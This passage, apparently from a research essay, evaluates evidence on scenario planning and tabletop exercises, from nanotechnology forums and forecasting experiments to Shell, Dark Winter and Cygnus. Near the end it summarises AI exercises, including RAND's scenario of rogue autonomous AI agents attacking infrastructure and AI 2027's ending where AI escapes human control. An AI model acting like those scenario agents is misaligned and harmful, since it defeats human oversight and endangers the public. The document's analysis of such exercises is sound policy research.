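The specialists who replied helped the team reduce nine scenes to six and bring them closer to current research. One of the six concerned ultracapacitors, which store electricity as batteries do but charge faster and last almost indefinitely. A search using the scene's keywords returned 126 publications from 2007 and 2008, but about 80 of them fell under "battery" and similar terms. A reader who saw only the total could easily have overestimated the amount of research on the device itself.

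### The citizens' forum of 2008

The centre also showed its vetted scenes to people who had not sought them out. In March 2008 it held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement. The forum was modelled on the Danish consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens study a subject, question experts and write recommendations together.

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe how the forum worked in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*. The 74 participants were in six groups across the United States and received $500 each. They read a 61-page briefing that included NanoFutures scenes, then met in their own groups for a weekend. Over the following weeks, all the groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. At the end of a second weekend, each group wrote a report that all its members could accept.

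The groups agreed about a good deal:

- All six doubted that regulation would be effective, and all wanted the public to have better information.
- Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted research money to go to treating disease first.
- Four wanted ethicists to have a formal part in decisions.
- Three worried about terrorists or unexpected military uses.

Participants supported bionic eyes before the forum but opposed them afterwards. Both times, they opposed drugs to stop prisoners from escaping. The only enhancement they supported at the end was an implant that detects diseases early. Specialists had already judged the bionic eyes and the prison drug technically plausible, so these answers reflect what participants wanted rather than what they thought engineers could build.

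Participants read in the briefing that working scientists had vetted the scenes. This may have given the scenes more authority than a few workshops at one university could justify. Every group read the same briefing, so the forum can't show whether vetting improved the discussion. To test this, the organisers would have had to give some groups unvetted scenes, perhaps including the adjustable tattoo, and compare how the groups spent their time.

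The participants resembled the country in sex, race and age, but not in politics. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, adds that the organisers selected 89 people, but only 73 completed questionnaires before and after taking part. Those who did not complete the second questionnaire were mostly white, and were more likely than the others to be well off and highly educated. Cobb found some benefits for the participants, but did not think it obvious that such forums are better than cheaper ways of informing people.

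### Did research or policy change?

The best evidence of an effect on research comes from a different exercise, a two-day workshop that Selin ran in November 2007. She held it with a laboratory that was developing a "doc-in-a-box", a device to detect disease before symptoms appear. The participants worked through four possible futures for the device. The idea of detecting diseases that nobody can cure so troubled one graduate student that she switched her research from diagnosing an exotic disease to diagnosing a more common infectious one.

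This is what anticipatory governance is supposed to achieve, but the account concerns only one student and comes from the centre's report to its funder. The centre also interviewed its scientific partners every year. Some senior scientists and graduate students saw the centre as a potential influence on how they thought about their research. They had chosen to work with the centre, so their answers don't show how it would affect other scientists.

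The citizens' forum had even less visible effect on policy. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter evaluating the event, notes that it had no formal link to decision-makers. Guston arranged a briefing for the nanotechnology caucus in Congress in March 2009, and participants in Colorado wrote an open letter to their representatives. By the end, participants were more confident that they could discuss such issues but less inclined to believe politicians would listen. For many of them, according to the chapter, the forum had become an academic exercise.

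Two graduate students at Berkeley compared the six reports with a 2008 Senate bill to renew the national nanotechnology programme. CNS-ASU cites their work as evidence that citizens can make recommendations relevant to policy. That is a fair reading, but the recommendations could be relevant without any senator having seen them.

Other countries gave citizens a more definite audience. The Danish Board of Technology passes the recommendations of its conferences to parliament. In Britain, the Nanodialogues project ran four public discussions with partners that included the Environment Agency and Unilever. According to Participedia, an online collection of such cases, the organisers designed each discussion around its partner's needs, and the partner used the results to help develop its policies. An organisation that has asked for advice has some reason to read it, though it may also choose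 questions whose answers won't embarrass it.

Teachers and museums wanted the NanoFutures scenes, which gave students something specific to argue about. The team had not expected this use, and for the second round it added discussion questions and further reading.

### What an engineer cannot check

The sewer surveillance scene relied on a political and legal assumption that the specialists' approval could not cover. The device compares DNA from waste water with a national registry that holds the genetic information of nearly all Americans and is open to the police. A biologist's expertise covers whether a machine could read the DNA quickly enough, but not whether Congress would create such a registry or whether courts would let the police use it this way.

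The team had tried to keep society out of its scenes and leave it to later discussion. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means that the parts of a scene that depend on institutions are never tested as strictly as the engineer's calculation tested the tattoo. Visitors to the website raised good questions about corrupt prisons and unequal health care, but nobody then checked their answers in the same way.

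Members of the public often care most about questions that a feasibility check doesn't cover, such as who will control a technology. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) reports on five discussion groups held in London and Manchester in 2005. Each group met twice for two hours and heard both hopeful and worried accounts of nanotechnology. People typically went from surprise to enthusiasm, especially about medicine, and then to doubt that anyone could govern the technology for the common good. At their first meeting, one group of mothers liked the idea of a better anti-wrinkle cream. At the second, after hearing that nobody knew whether the particles were safe, one of them said she wouldn't put it on her face even if someone paid her. Participants' doubts were largely about the people in charge. They expected powerful organisations to decide how fast the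 technology developed and to keep the public uninformed.

In March 2010, the Arizona centre held a half-day workshop on making fuel from sunlight, which brought natural scientists together with historians, sociologists and political scientists. The participants agreed that new energy systems were urgently needed, but thought that society lacked the political will to convert its factories fast enough. This obstacle could delay the technology by decades, yet a roadmap of technical breakthroughs would not have included it.

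Institutions started some scenario projects. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology scenarios from Europe's Nanologue* summarises three futures from a project funded by the European Commission. In the first, "Disaster recovery", poor regulation leads to a major accident, the public becomes alarmed and development slows. In the second, regulation is strong and social needs shape the technology. In the third, science advances faster than expected.

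No equation could rule out "Disaster recovery". To judge it, specialists would need to know how often regulators have missed similar dangers, whether companies would report early accidents, and how the public has reacted to past disasters. Historians and lawyers know something about each of these, but they have nothing equivalent to an engineer's equations. Regulators may also change their behaviour because they have read the scenario.

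Adding methods doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Too Enabling to Fail*, Surber (2025) studied how Europe has governed nanotechnology through codes of conduct, standards and public engagement as well as law. He argues that these tools can multiply uncertainty, and that they can't simply fill a gap in regulation, because safety and innovation remain in political tension. People have to negotiate that tension whatever procedure they use to examine the future.

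Scenarios involving conflict are just as hard to vet. Once Drexler and Phoenix had argued that grey goo would need a deliberate builder, its plausibility depended on what people would do as well as on what was technically possible. Physicists and chemists might eventually settle whether a self-copying machine could survive outside a laboratory, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government or terrorist group would want to build one, or whether anyone would stop them in time.

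## Controlled studies of scenario exercises

A controlled study gives a scenario to some people and not to others, which the citizens' forum of 2008 did not do. Weaker designs record the same people's judgments before and after an exercise. Both kinds used to be rare. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reported finding only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022) reviewed 21 studies, 16 of them with professionals, that covered a wider range of effects. The studies concern subjects such as phone sales, freight and company strategy, so applying them to AI catastrophe again takes some guesswork.

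### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Planners often recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence. If a forecaster gives a range for each of 100 quantities and says she is 90% sure of each range, about 90 of the true values should fall inside. If only 50 do, she is overconfident and her ranges are too narrow.

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios widen the ranges people give when estimating quantities. MBA students gave ranges for quantities that mattered to a problem they had chosen, such as a company's market share, before and after constructing several scenarios. In the first experiment, with 65 students and 63 of their friends, the ranges widened. In the second, with 75 students, extreme scenarios tended to narrow them.

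The ranges may have widened because the scenarios reminded people of causes they had neglected, as a longer list of diagnoses did for the Stanford doctors. Schoemaker suggests that a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which offsets people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. But the two biases won't necessarily cancel out, and people may reject a story that seems too extreme. A sceptic who reads about AI killing everyone by 2030 could likewise become more confident that no such catastrophe will happen.

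Scenario writers can also contradict themselves without noticing. In another of Schoemaker's experiments, 109 MBA students estimated how strongly the trends and uncertainties in a business case were correlated, and most gave answers that could not all be true. For example, if AI investment and chip sales have a correlation of 0.9, and so do chip sales and AI's abilities, then investment and abilities must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Someone who gave those first two estimates and also said that investment and abilities were unrelated would be contradicting herself, although each of the three answers is possible by itself. Checking outcomes two at a time, as the Government Office for Science did, can miss contradictions of this kind.

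Kuhn and Sniezek's result in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) seems to conflict with Schoemaker's. They gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked for forecasts of quantities such as the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

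Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no comparison group and that his students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two experiments also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek measured people's stated confidence separately from the uncertainty implied by their ranges, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the implied uncertainty. Someone who has read two stories about AI may feel better informed, and so more confident, but give a wider range of dates for its arrival.

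Even if scenarios do widen ranges, there may be easier ways to do it, such as asking for "surprising" values, as Derbyshire and colleagues did.

### When scenarios made forecasts worse

It is hard to say whether a wider range or a changed forecast is an improvement when nobody knows the right answer. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided this problem by inventing weekly demand data that varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. They showed 68 business students charts of this demand for six phones and tablets, and the students forecast the following week's demand and decided how many of each product to make.

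The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other.

| Group | Average error of forecasts (units) | Expected sales from production decisions (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
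| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The scenarios made forecasts about 40% less accurate and led to slightly worse decisions. The students were also overconfident with or without scenarios. The true standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others, but the students' answers implied only about 5 or 6 for both.

Students who read scenarios nevertheless rated them as useful for forecasting, at 4.4 out of 5 for the mild ones and 4.3 for the strong ones. This is a good reason to distrust feedback forms, since participants who say an AI exercise sharpened their thinking may be sincere but wrong. The students also rated the mild and strong scenarios as almost equally realistic, and the two kinds affected their forecasts about equally, so toning down a scenario's language may do less than its writer expects.

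The four studies that measured confidence thus disagree about what scenarios do to it:

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students and friends | Their own earlier answers | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Students who read no scenario | Higher confidence |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | Students who saw only charts | No reduction in overconfidence |
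| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Their own earlier answers | Same average confidence |

Only the second and third studies compared people who read scenarios with people who did not, and neither supports the claim that scenarios make people less sure of themselves.

### One scenario or several?

Planners usually present several scenarios so that no single one dominates. But Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios can make forecasters react more strongly to random changes in demand. When the latest week's demand was ten units further above average, students who saw only the charts raised their forecasts for the steadier products by about 11 units, although the rise was random. Students who also had scenarios raised theirs by about 15, apparently because they paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other one.

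*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports a related experiment in which people made forecasts from one scenario, and some of them had also seen a second scenario that described the opposite future. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts from the first scenario and were more confident in them, even though the second scenario described a different world and should have made no difference.

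These results complicate the advice of Redelmeier and colleagues to compare possibilities described in similar detail. Someone who reads a takeover story and an equally detailed reassuring one may remember the first and ignore the second in the week after the Hugging Face break-in, but do the opposite after a quiet year. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that separate groups could each work on one scenario before anyone makes a decision, which would at least ensure that somebody took each scenario seriously.

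### The wording of a choice

People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses, a tendency psychologists call framing bias. An official might approve an AI monitoring system when told that it catches 90% of rogue agents, but reject it when told that it misses 10%.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. Some students completed the whole process, while others stopped after the fourth step. According to Gökmen, Meissner and Wulf recommend the full process.

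A plausible explanation is that people who have worked through several futures think about what would happen and rely less on the wording of the choice. But according to Gökmen, the traditional tools also reduced the bias, so part of the benefit may come from any structured thinking. The result for framing is better evidence than the one for decision quality, because the students rated their own decisions, and Goodwin and colleagues' students praised scenarios that had made their forecasts worse.

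### What experts did with roads and ports

Phadnis and colleagues studied people more like the officials who would use an AI scenario. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, where participants assessed real investments the agencies had chosen, such as highways and rail lines, looking 30 years ahead. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and they knew that the agency would use their advice.

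A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They then received one of three or four scenarios at random. In the morning, the people assigned to each scenario watched a video about it, discussed what it implied and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon, all the groups met and compared results. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

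At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 71% of judgments had changed by lunchtime, in either the advice or the confidence behind it. The direction partly depended on the scenario:

- Of the changed judgments about investments the group had found useful, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments.
- Of those about investments the group had found wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgments.

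The effect is smaller than it first appears. Compared with the average for all changed judgments, about 21 more of the 404 judgments moved in the direction that fitted the scenario. Experts who were completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgments. They may have dismissed whatever contradicted them, but someone already certain that an investment is good also can't become more favourable to it.

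Average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% at the end of the day. Some experts became more confident and others less, but these changes nearly cancelled out.

In the third workshop, on flexibility, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. For AI, a similar shift might mean favoring a law that lets regulators require safety tests, and tighten or relax them, over one that bans a fixed list of systems.

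#### How much the workshops caused

The workshops had no comparison group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Some of the 71% would probably have changed anyway, since people who place themselves on a seven-point scale twice in a week often choose a neighbouring point the second time. The experts had also just voted on which investments were useful, and may have wanted their later answers to agree with their votes. The afternoon discussion asked them to identify investments that worked in most scenarios, which could have given them the idea of flexibility. The statistical tests treated the 351 choices in the third workshop as independent, although each expert made 13 of them, so the results are less certain than they look.

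Still, random inconsistency would not explain why judgments moved towards whatever suited the scenario. Phadnis and colleagues think the experts used what they already knew about a road or port to find new reasons for or against it. If the same thing happens with AI, an official who spends a morning on a takeover scenario will come to favour measures against a takeover, such as ways to shut systems down, while one who spends it on an unemployment scenario will favour retraining. Neither will have learned anything about which future is more plausible, so whoever chooses the scenario will have some influence over the policy.

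### Reading a story and taking part in one

Gökmen's review includes an experiment by Sedor in which 86 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. Analysts who received information arranged as a scenario made more optimistic forecasts for the second year than those who received it as a list, but the difference for the first year could have been due to chance. A follow-up with 49 MBA students confirmed that the arrangement mattered more than the content. The analysts' result resembles the effect of adding a cause in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and it occurred among professionals working on a familiar task.

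Making up a story can have the opposite effect if it takes effort. Min and Arkes asked people engaged to be married to plan ahead in either two easy steps or five harder ones. When they surveyed 105 of the original 185 again, those given the harder task had made more realistic predictions. Participants in an AI exercise who have to work out each step of a takeover, including where the electricity comes from, might similarly become less credulous than people who read a finished story.

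Gökmen concludes that people should develop scenarios themselves, because participants in two studies, one by Kuhn and Sniezek and one by Phadnis and colleagues, partly or wholly rejected scenarios that others had written. Neither study compared reading a scenario with writing one. Goodwin and colleagues cite other research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident but also found the scenarios more plausible. Finding them more plausible is a drawback if the purpose is to judge plausibility, since writing a scenario adds no evidence that it could happen.

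A workshop also combines several possible influences. The transport experts read a scenario, watched a video, argued with colleagues and heard from the other groups, so nobody can say which changed their minds. Frith and Tapinos (2020) criticize research on scenario planning for rarely showing how any recommended feature leads to a particular outcome.

This gap matters for wargames and tabletop exercises about AI, in which participants take roles and respond as events unfold. Playing a minister whose power grid has just failed is very different from reading about phone sales. The organisers also decide what happens next. If their rules let the AI system escape in the third round, participants may leave more worried about escape, even though the exercise gave them only the organisers' assumption and no evidence for it. Surveys taken before and after the exercise can't distinguish changes of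 mind caused by evidence from those caused by the organisers' assumptions.

### Counting the workshop studies

Many of the 21 studies in Gökmen's review used questionnaires about how participants think or feel about their organisation. In one study, participants' resilience scores changed significantly after scenario workshops (p = 0.02), while non-participants' scores did not (p = 0.07). This doesn't show that the workshops worked, because the two results are so similar that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A proper test would compare the groups directly.

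The same review lists a study of creativity at work and another of grief over organisational change. Both had 48 people in the workshops and 44 in the comparison group, as in the study of resilience. All three may therefore describe the same 92 people. If so, they provide much less evidence than three separate trials would. Workshop participants reported more freedom, trust and willingness to take risks, but no more debate or support for ideas. Their grief increased, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

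*Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency's review of attempts to evaluate scenarios, likewise found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about scenarios.

### From judgments to decisions

Most of these studies measured what people thought within hours of reading or discussing a scenario. Phadnis and colleagues don't know how long the changes in their experts' judgments lasted, and the experts were not accountable for the investments they recommended. An official may leave a workshop convinced that the government needs a plan for rogue AI agents, but have little time to work on one and no control over the budget. Balarezo and Nielsen, in *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, try to connect the inputs to scenario planning with its process and results. Gökmen notes their concern that researchers know little about how individual learning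 becomes organisational learning.

Totin and colleagues interviewed 26 people from agriculture, food security and environmental work a year after a scenario workshop. The participants reported stronger professional networks and some joint events, but the researchers found no effect on policy. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how many of those contacts would have formed anyway. In another study, of 22 British water companies, the larger ones that used scenarios tended to perform better, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

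A better study would recruit teams that must make decisions about AI in the coming year. Each team would first list those decisions and say what it currently intends to do. One team might be deciding whether to pay for outside tests of a model, and another whether to write a plan for responding to an AI attack on the power grid. Researchers would then randomly assign each team to a scenario exercise or to a briefing of the same length with the same facts. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) used a similar comparison, in which participants recommended a fishery management strategy using a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts.

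After a year, people who didn't know which teams had done the exercise would check each team's budgets and minutes to see what it had decided. They shouldn't rely on asking participants whether the exercise helped.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of the briefed teams fund a particular safety measure and 50% of the exercise teams do. Researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would have to count teams rather than individuals, because colleagues influence each other. Few governments have 186 teams making decisions about AI, so several countries or many companies would need to take part.

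Even a clear effect would not show that the exercise had improved anyone's decisions. Researchers could learn more by giving some teams a takeover scenario and others a reassuring one. If each group's decisions moved towards what suited its scenario, the exercise would be a means of persuasion. The teams could also forecast events in the coming year, such as whether an AI agent will break into another company's systems. Their accuracy would show whether they had become better at judging the near future, but not whether they were right about a catastrophe.

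## Exercises that changed decisions and exercises that did not

Nobody has run such a trial, so the evidence about decisions comes from the histories of particular exercises. What officials did after an exercise is easy to establish, but whether they would have done it anyway is much harder to determine and usually requires meeting minutes, budgets or testimony from the time.

### Shell before the oil crisis

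The most famous success is the scenario work of the oil company Shell. Its book about 40 years of scenarios (Shell, 2013) describes how a team of economists, engineers and scientists started the work in the 1960s. By 1973 the team had asked managers to consider what would happen in an oil crisis. That October, war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, and Arab states angry at the West's support for Israel imposed an oil embargo. Shell says its decision-makers were ready because they had already imagined such a crisis.

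Shell's team had good reasons to expect trouble. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains that the Gulf states were clearly becoming the most influential suppliers, so the price of oil would depend on their political choices as well as on reserves and drilling.

Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, wanted to change how managers saw the world, not to predict the date of a crisis. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s but then failed more often, sometimes dramatically. His team therefore spelled out what would have to happen for cheap oil to keep flowing. Companies would have to find enormous new fields, producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Wack called these conditions miracles. A manager who considered a crisis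 far-fetched now had to explain why he expected all three to hold.

It is less clear what the managers then did. The usual account is that they slowed investment in new refineries sooner than Shell's rivals did. This account comes mainly from Wack and the company, who both had reason to remember the scenarios kindly, and nobody can say how Shell would have coped without them. The team had also written several scenarios, and people tend to remember the one that came true. Harvard Business Review (2013) more cautiously credits the planners with envisioning the decade's turmoil "to some extent". A strategy+business profile of Wack counts Shell among the many companies that find it hard to turn scenarios into decisions.

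### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

In June 2001, a group of mostly former American officials spent two days at Andrews Air Force Base acting as the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other institutions organised the exercise, called Dark Winter. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine, which was far too few, and within two weeks of simulated time the disease had spread to 25 states.

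The US government ordered 40 million new doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000. In late 2001 it decided to buy enough for every American, and in December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the country would vaccinate about half a million soldiers and offer the vaccine to health workers.

Dark Winter may have contributed to these decisions, since its organisers briefed Congress and senior officials. But the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people came between the exercise and the larger order, and could by themselves explain a sudden interest in bioterrorism. The exercise probably did no more than help direct that interest towards smallpox, which officials were already worried about, as the order of 2000 shows.

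Critics also disputed the scenario's assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Other researchers had put the number between about 3.5 and 6. One case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection if each person infects ten others, but only 125 if each infects five.

Even if Dark Winter changed policy, it isn't obvious that the change was good. No attack came, fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers accepted the vaccine, and some recipients developed heart inflammation. A large stockpile was still a reasonable precaution.

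### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed some 60,000 people. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise, called Hurricane Pam. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans thirteen months later.

These were the right people, and they left with draft plans instead of general lessons. Congressional investigators later found that the plans helped in some areas, including search and rescue and temporary medical care. The plan for moving people without cars was unfinished. FEMA had put off a follow-up workshop because it lacked money for travel, and officials were still working on transport in the summer of 2005.

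This is better evidence than Shell's, because the same officials took part in one exercise and then did better on the subjects for which they had completed a plan. However, some of the difference may come from the subjects themselves, since moving tens of thousands of people out of a city in two days is hard with any plan.

### Cygnus, Alice and Crimson Contagion

The best-documented case is British. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, examines Exercise Cygnus in detail. The inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath, so its account does not depend on the organisers of the exercises.

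Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local bodies and six prisons. They responded to a simulated influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population infected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Officials drew up 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

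Ministers did respond at first. In February 2017, a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the country faced. It agreed that officials should consider three more subjects: asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways to slow transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left all three subjects out of its work plan.

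The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Hallett doubts that Yellowhammer fully explains the delay, because the board was already going to miss its deadline.

The board may even have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had felt reassured that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". Cygnus did lead to some finished work, including a draft emergency law and plans for handling large numbers of deaths.

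Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise eight months before Cygnus, was closer to what happened in 2020. Health officials considered an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They proposed 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had contained MERS and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did. Officials completed neither the briefing nor the work on quarantine.

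Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on past exercises. That seems right for social care and protective equipment, which came up repeatedly. It is less clear that Britain would have been better prepared to contain the virus, because no British exercise had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when it was too late to practise containment.

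The American equivalent was Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran with other agencies and 12 states between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus arrived from China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure who was in charge, and found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The White House later said it had responded with an executive order in September 2019, but that order concerned influenza vaccines. Officials knew of the weaknesses, but Covid-19 arrived within five months of the exercise, which was too little time to build factories. Crimson Contagion is therefore a poor test of whether an exercise can lead to change.

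| Exercise | Who took part | What followed | Evidence that the exercise caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's scenarios, by 1973 | Planners and senior managers | Reportedly, slower investment in refineries | Weak: mostly insiders' accounts |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Mostly former officials | Enough smallpox vaccine for everyone | Weak: two real attacks came first |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | About 300 responsible officials | Plans for rescue and medical care; none completed for transport | Moderate: official investigations |
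| Alice, 2016 | Health officials | 12 actions that nobody owned | Strong evidence that key actions were not done |
| Cygnus, 2016 | More than 950 people | A draft law and some plans; 14 of 22 lessons incomplete | Strong: documents and sworn testimony |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Federal and state officials | An order on influenza vaccines | Weak: the White House's own claim |

### What separates the cases

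Having current decision-makers take part matters less than it seems. Cygnus included simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, while Dark Winter's participants were mostly former officials, yet a larger change in policy followed Dark Winter.

Whether a decision is already pending seems to matter more. Shell's managers already had to decide about refineries, and the American government was already buying smallpox vaccine, so both could act on a scenario by changing an existing plan. Cygnus ended with the finding that the whole system was inadequate, which no single official could fix by signing an order.

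The clearest difference between finished and unfinished work is whether someone had the job, the money and a date for reporting back. The actions from Alice failed because nobody was responsible for them. The Cygnus programme had a board but too few staff. The transport plan from Hurricane Pam stalled partly because there was no money for travel expenses.

For an exercise to change decisions, attention to its subject also has to last. Ministers cared about pandemics in February 2017, but their staff then had to work on an urgent problem instead. A frightening real event can keep attention on a threat, as the anthrax letters did for smallpox, but the organisers of an exercise can't arrange one.

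Six histories are too few to establish a rule, especially when people remember these exercises because of what happened next. If a government fixes a weakness after an exercise and the disaster never comes, there is no public inquiry and probably no famous story. The known cases therefore make exercises look less useful than they may be.

The European Environment Agency reached many of the same conclusions in a broader 2009 review of scenario studies, which gives four reasons why even well-made scenarios fail to influence policy. The information may be irrelevant, the people who matter may not support the work, the organisation may have no place for it in its routines, or the organisers may overlook how the institution works. Axel Volkery managed the review and Teresa Ribeiro guided it, according to its acknowledgements. In *Scenario planning in public policy*, an article published the same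 year, they found that governments used scenarios mostly early on, to raise awareness of a problem, and less often to choose or carry out a policy.

The lack of routine describes Alice and Cygnus well, and naming owners and following up regularly are ways to create a routine. But the four reasons leave out timing. Crimson Contagion might have avoided all four problems and still come too late. Volkery and Ribeiro's finding also suggests that judging a scenario only by the decisions that follow is too strict, since it might first have to make people take a problem seriously.

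Such effects are hard to find later. In 2015, Oteros-Rozas and colleagues reviewed 23 scenario projects and found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. Riedy (2009), in *The influence of futures work on public policy and sustainability*, recommends better methods, political engagement, training and wider participation. The British cases suggest also listing who will do what by when. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include publishing a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, followed by an action plan, unless national security prevents it.

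### Games about an AI race

The best-known AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play AI companies and the governments of countries such as the United States and China. Each team chooses its policies and research, and facilitators decide what happens as a result.

The organisers have published what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered because a team could steal what its rivals had developed, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

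A pattern across 43 games is better evidence than the result of one, because a few eccentric players are unlikely to have caused it. But the organisers are the only source for these patterns, and repetition doesn't remove the influence of their rules. For example, security will matter in every game if the rules make theft easy.

*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game held in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

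Former officials took part in the session, but none of them still had the power to make the decisions it covered. It could still have influenced them, for instance by giving them something to tell their successors.

### RAND's rogue AI exercise

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has run exercises closer to the work of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", beginning in the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council for two hours, without preparation.

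In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Participants found that the right response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if it was China, but if it was a rogue AI they wanted China's help to shut down networks before it spread further, and they could hardly do both. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by the second turn, given how far the agents had already spread in RAND's scenario.

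A more useful result is the list of measures that participants would take no matter who was responsible. These measures included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, ways to isolate data centres that attackers might have compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots. An official who considers a rogue AI far-fetched could adopt them to protect against China or criminals.

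Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, fewer than the setting suggests. Eleven of those 17 were in the fourth run, while the third had one official and eleven analysts. But the officials included former deputy secretaries and current staff from several departments, so some knew these jobs well.

RAND is the only source for what participants said and did, and its analysts selected the main issues from notes. RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on AI safety, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Smith and colleagues describe the capabilities and plans that participants wanted, but this does not show that an agency later paid for any of them.

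The same is true of a larger set of exercises on misuse. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. Participants' top priority was better surveillance and early warning of new diseases. Public health specialists have wanted that for years, so if a government pays for it, RAND would struggle to claim credit.

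### AI 2027 and its readers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has reached far more people than any of these games. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. In the "race" ending, they escape human control, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trends, expert advice and about 25 tabletop exercises, and said they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend a policy.

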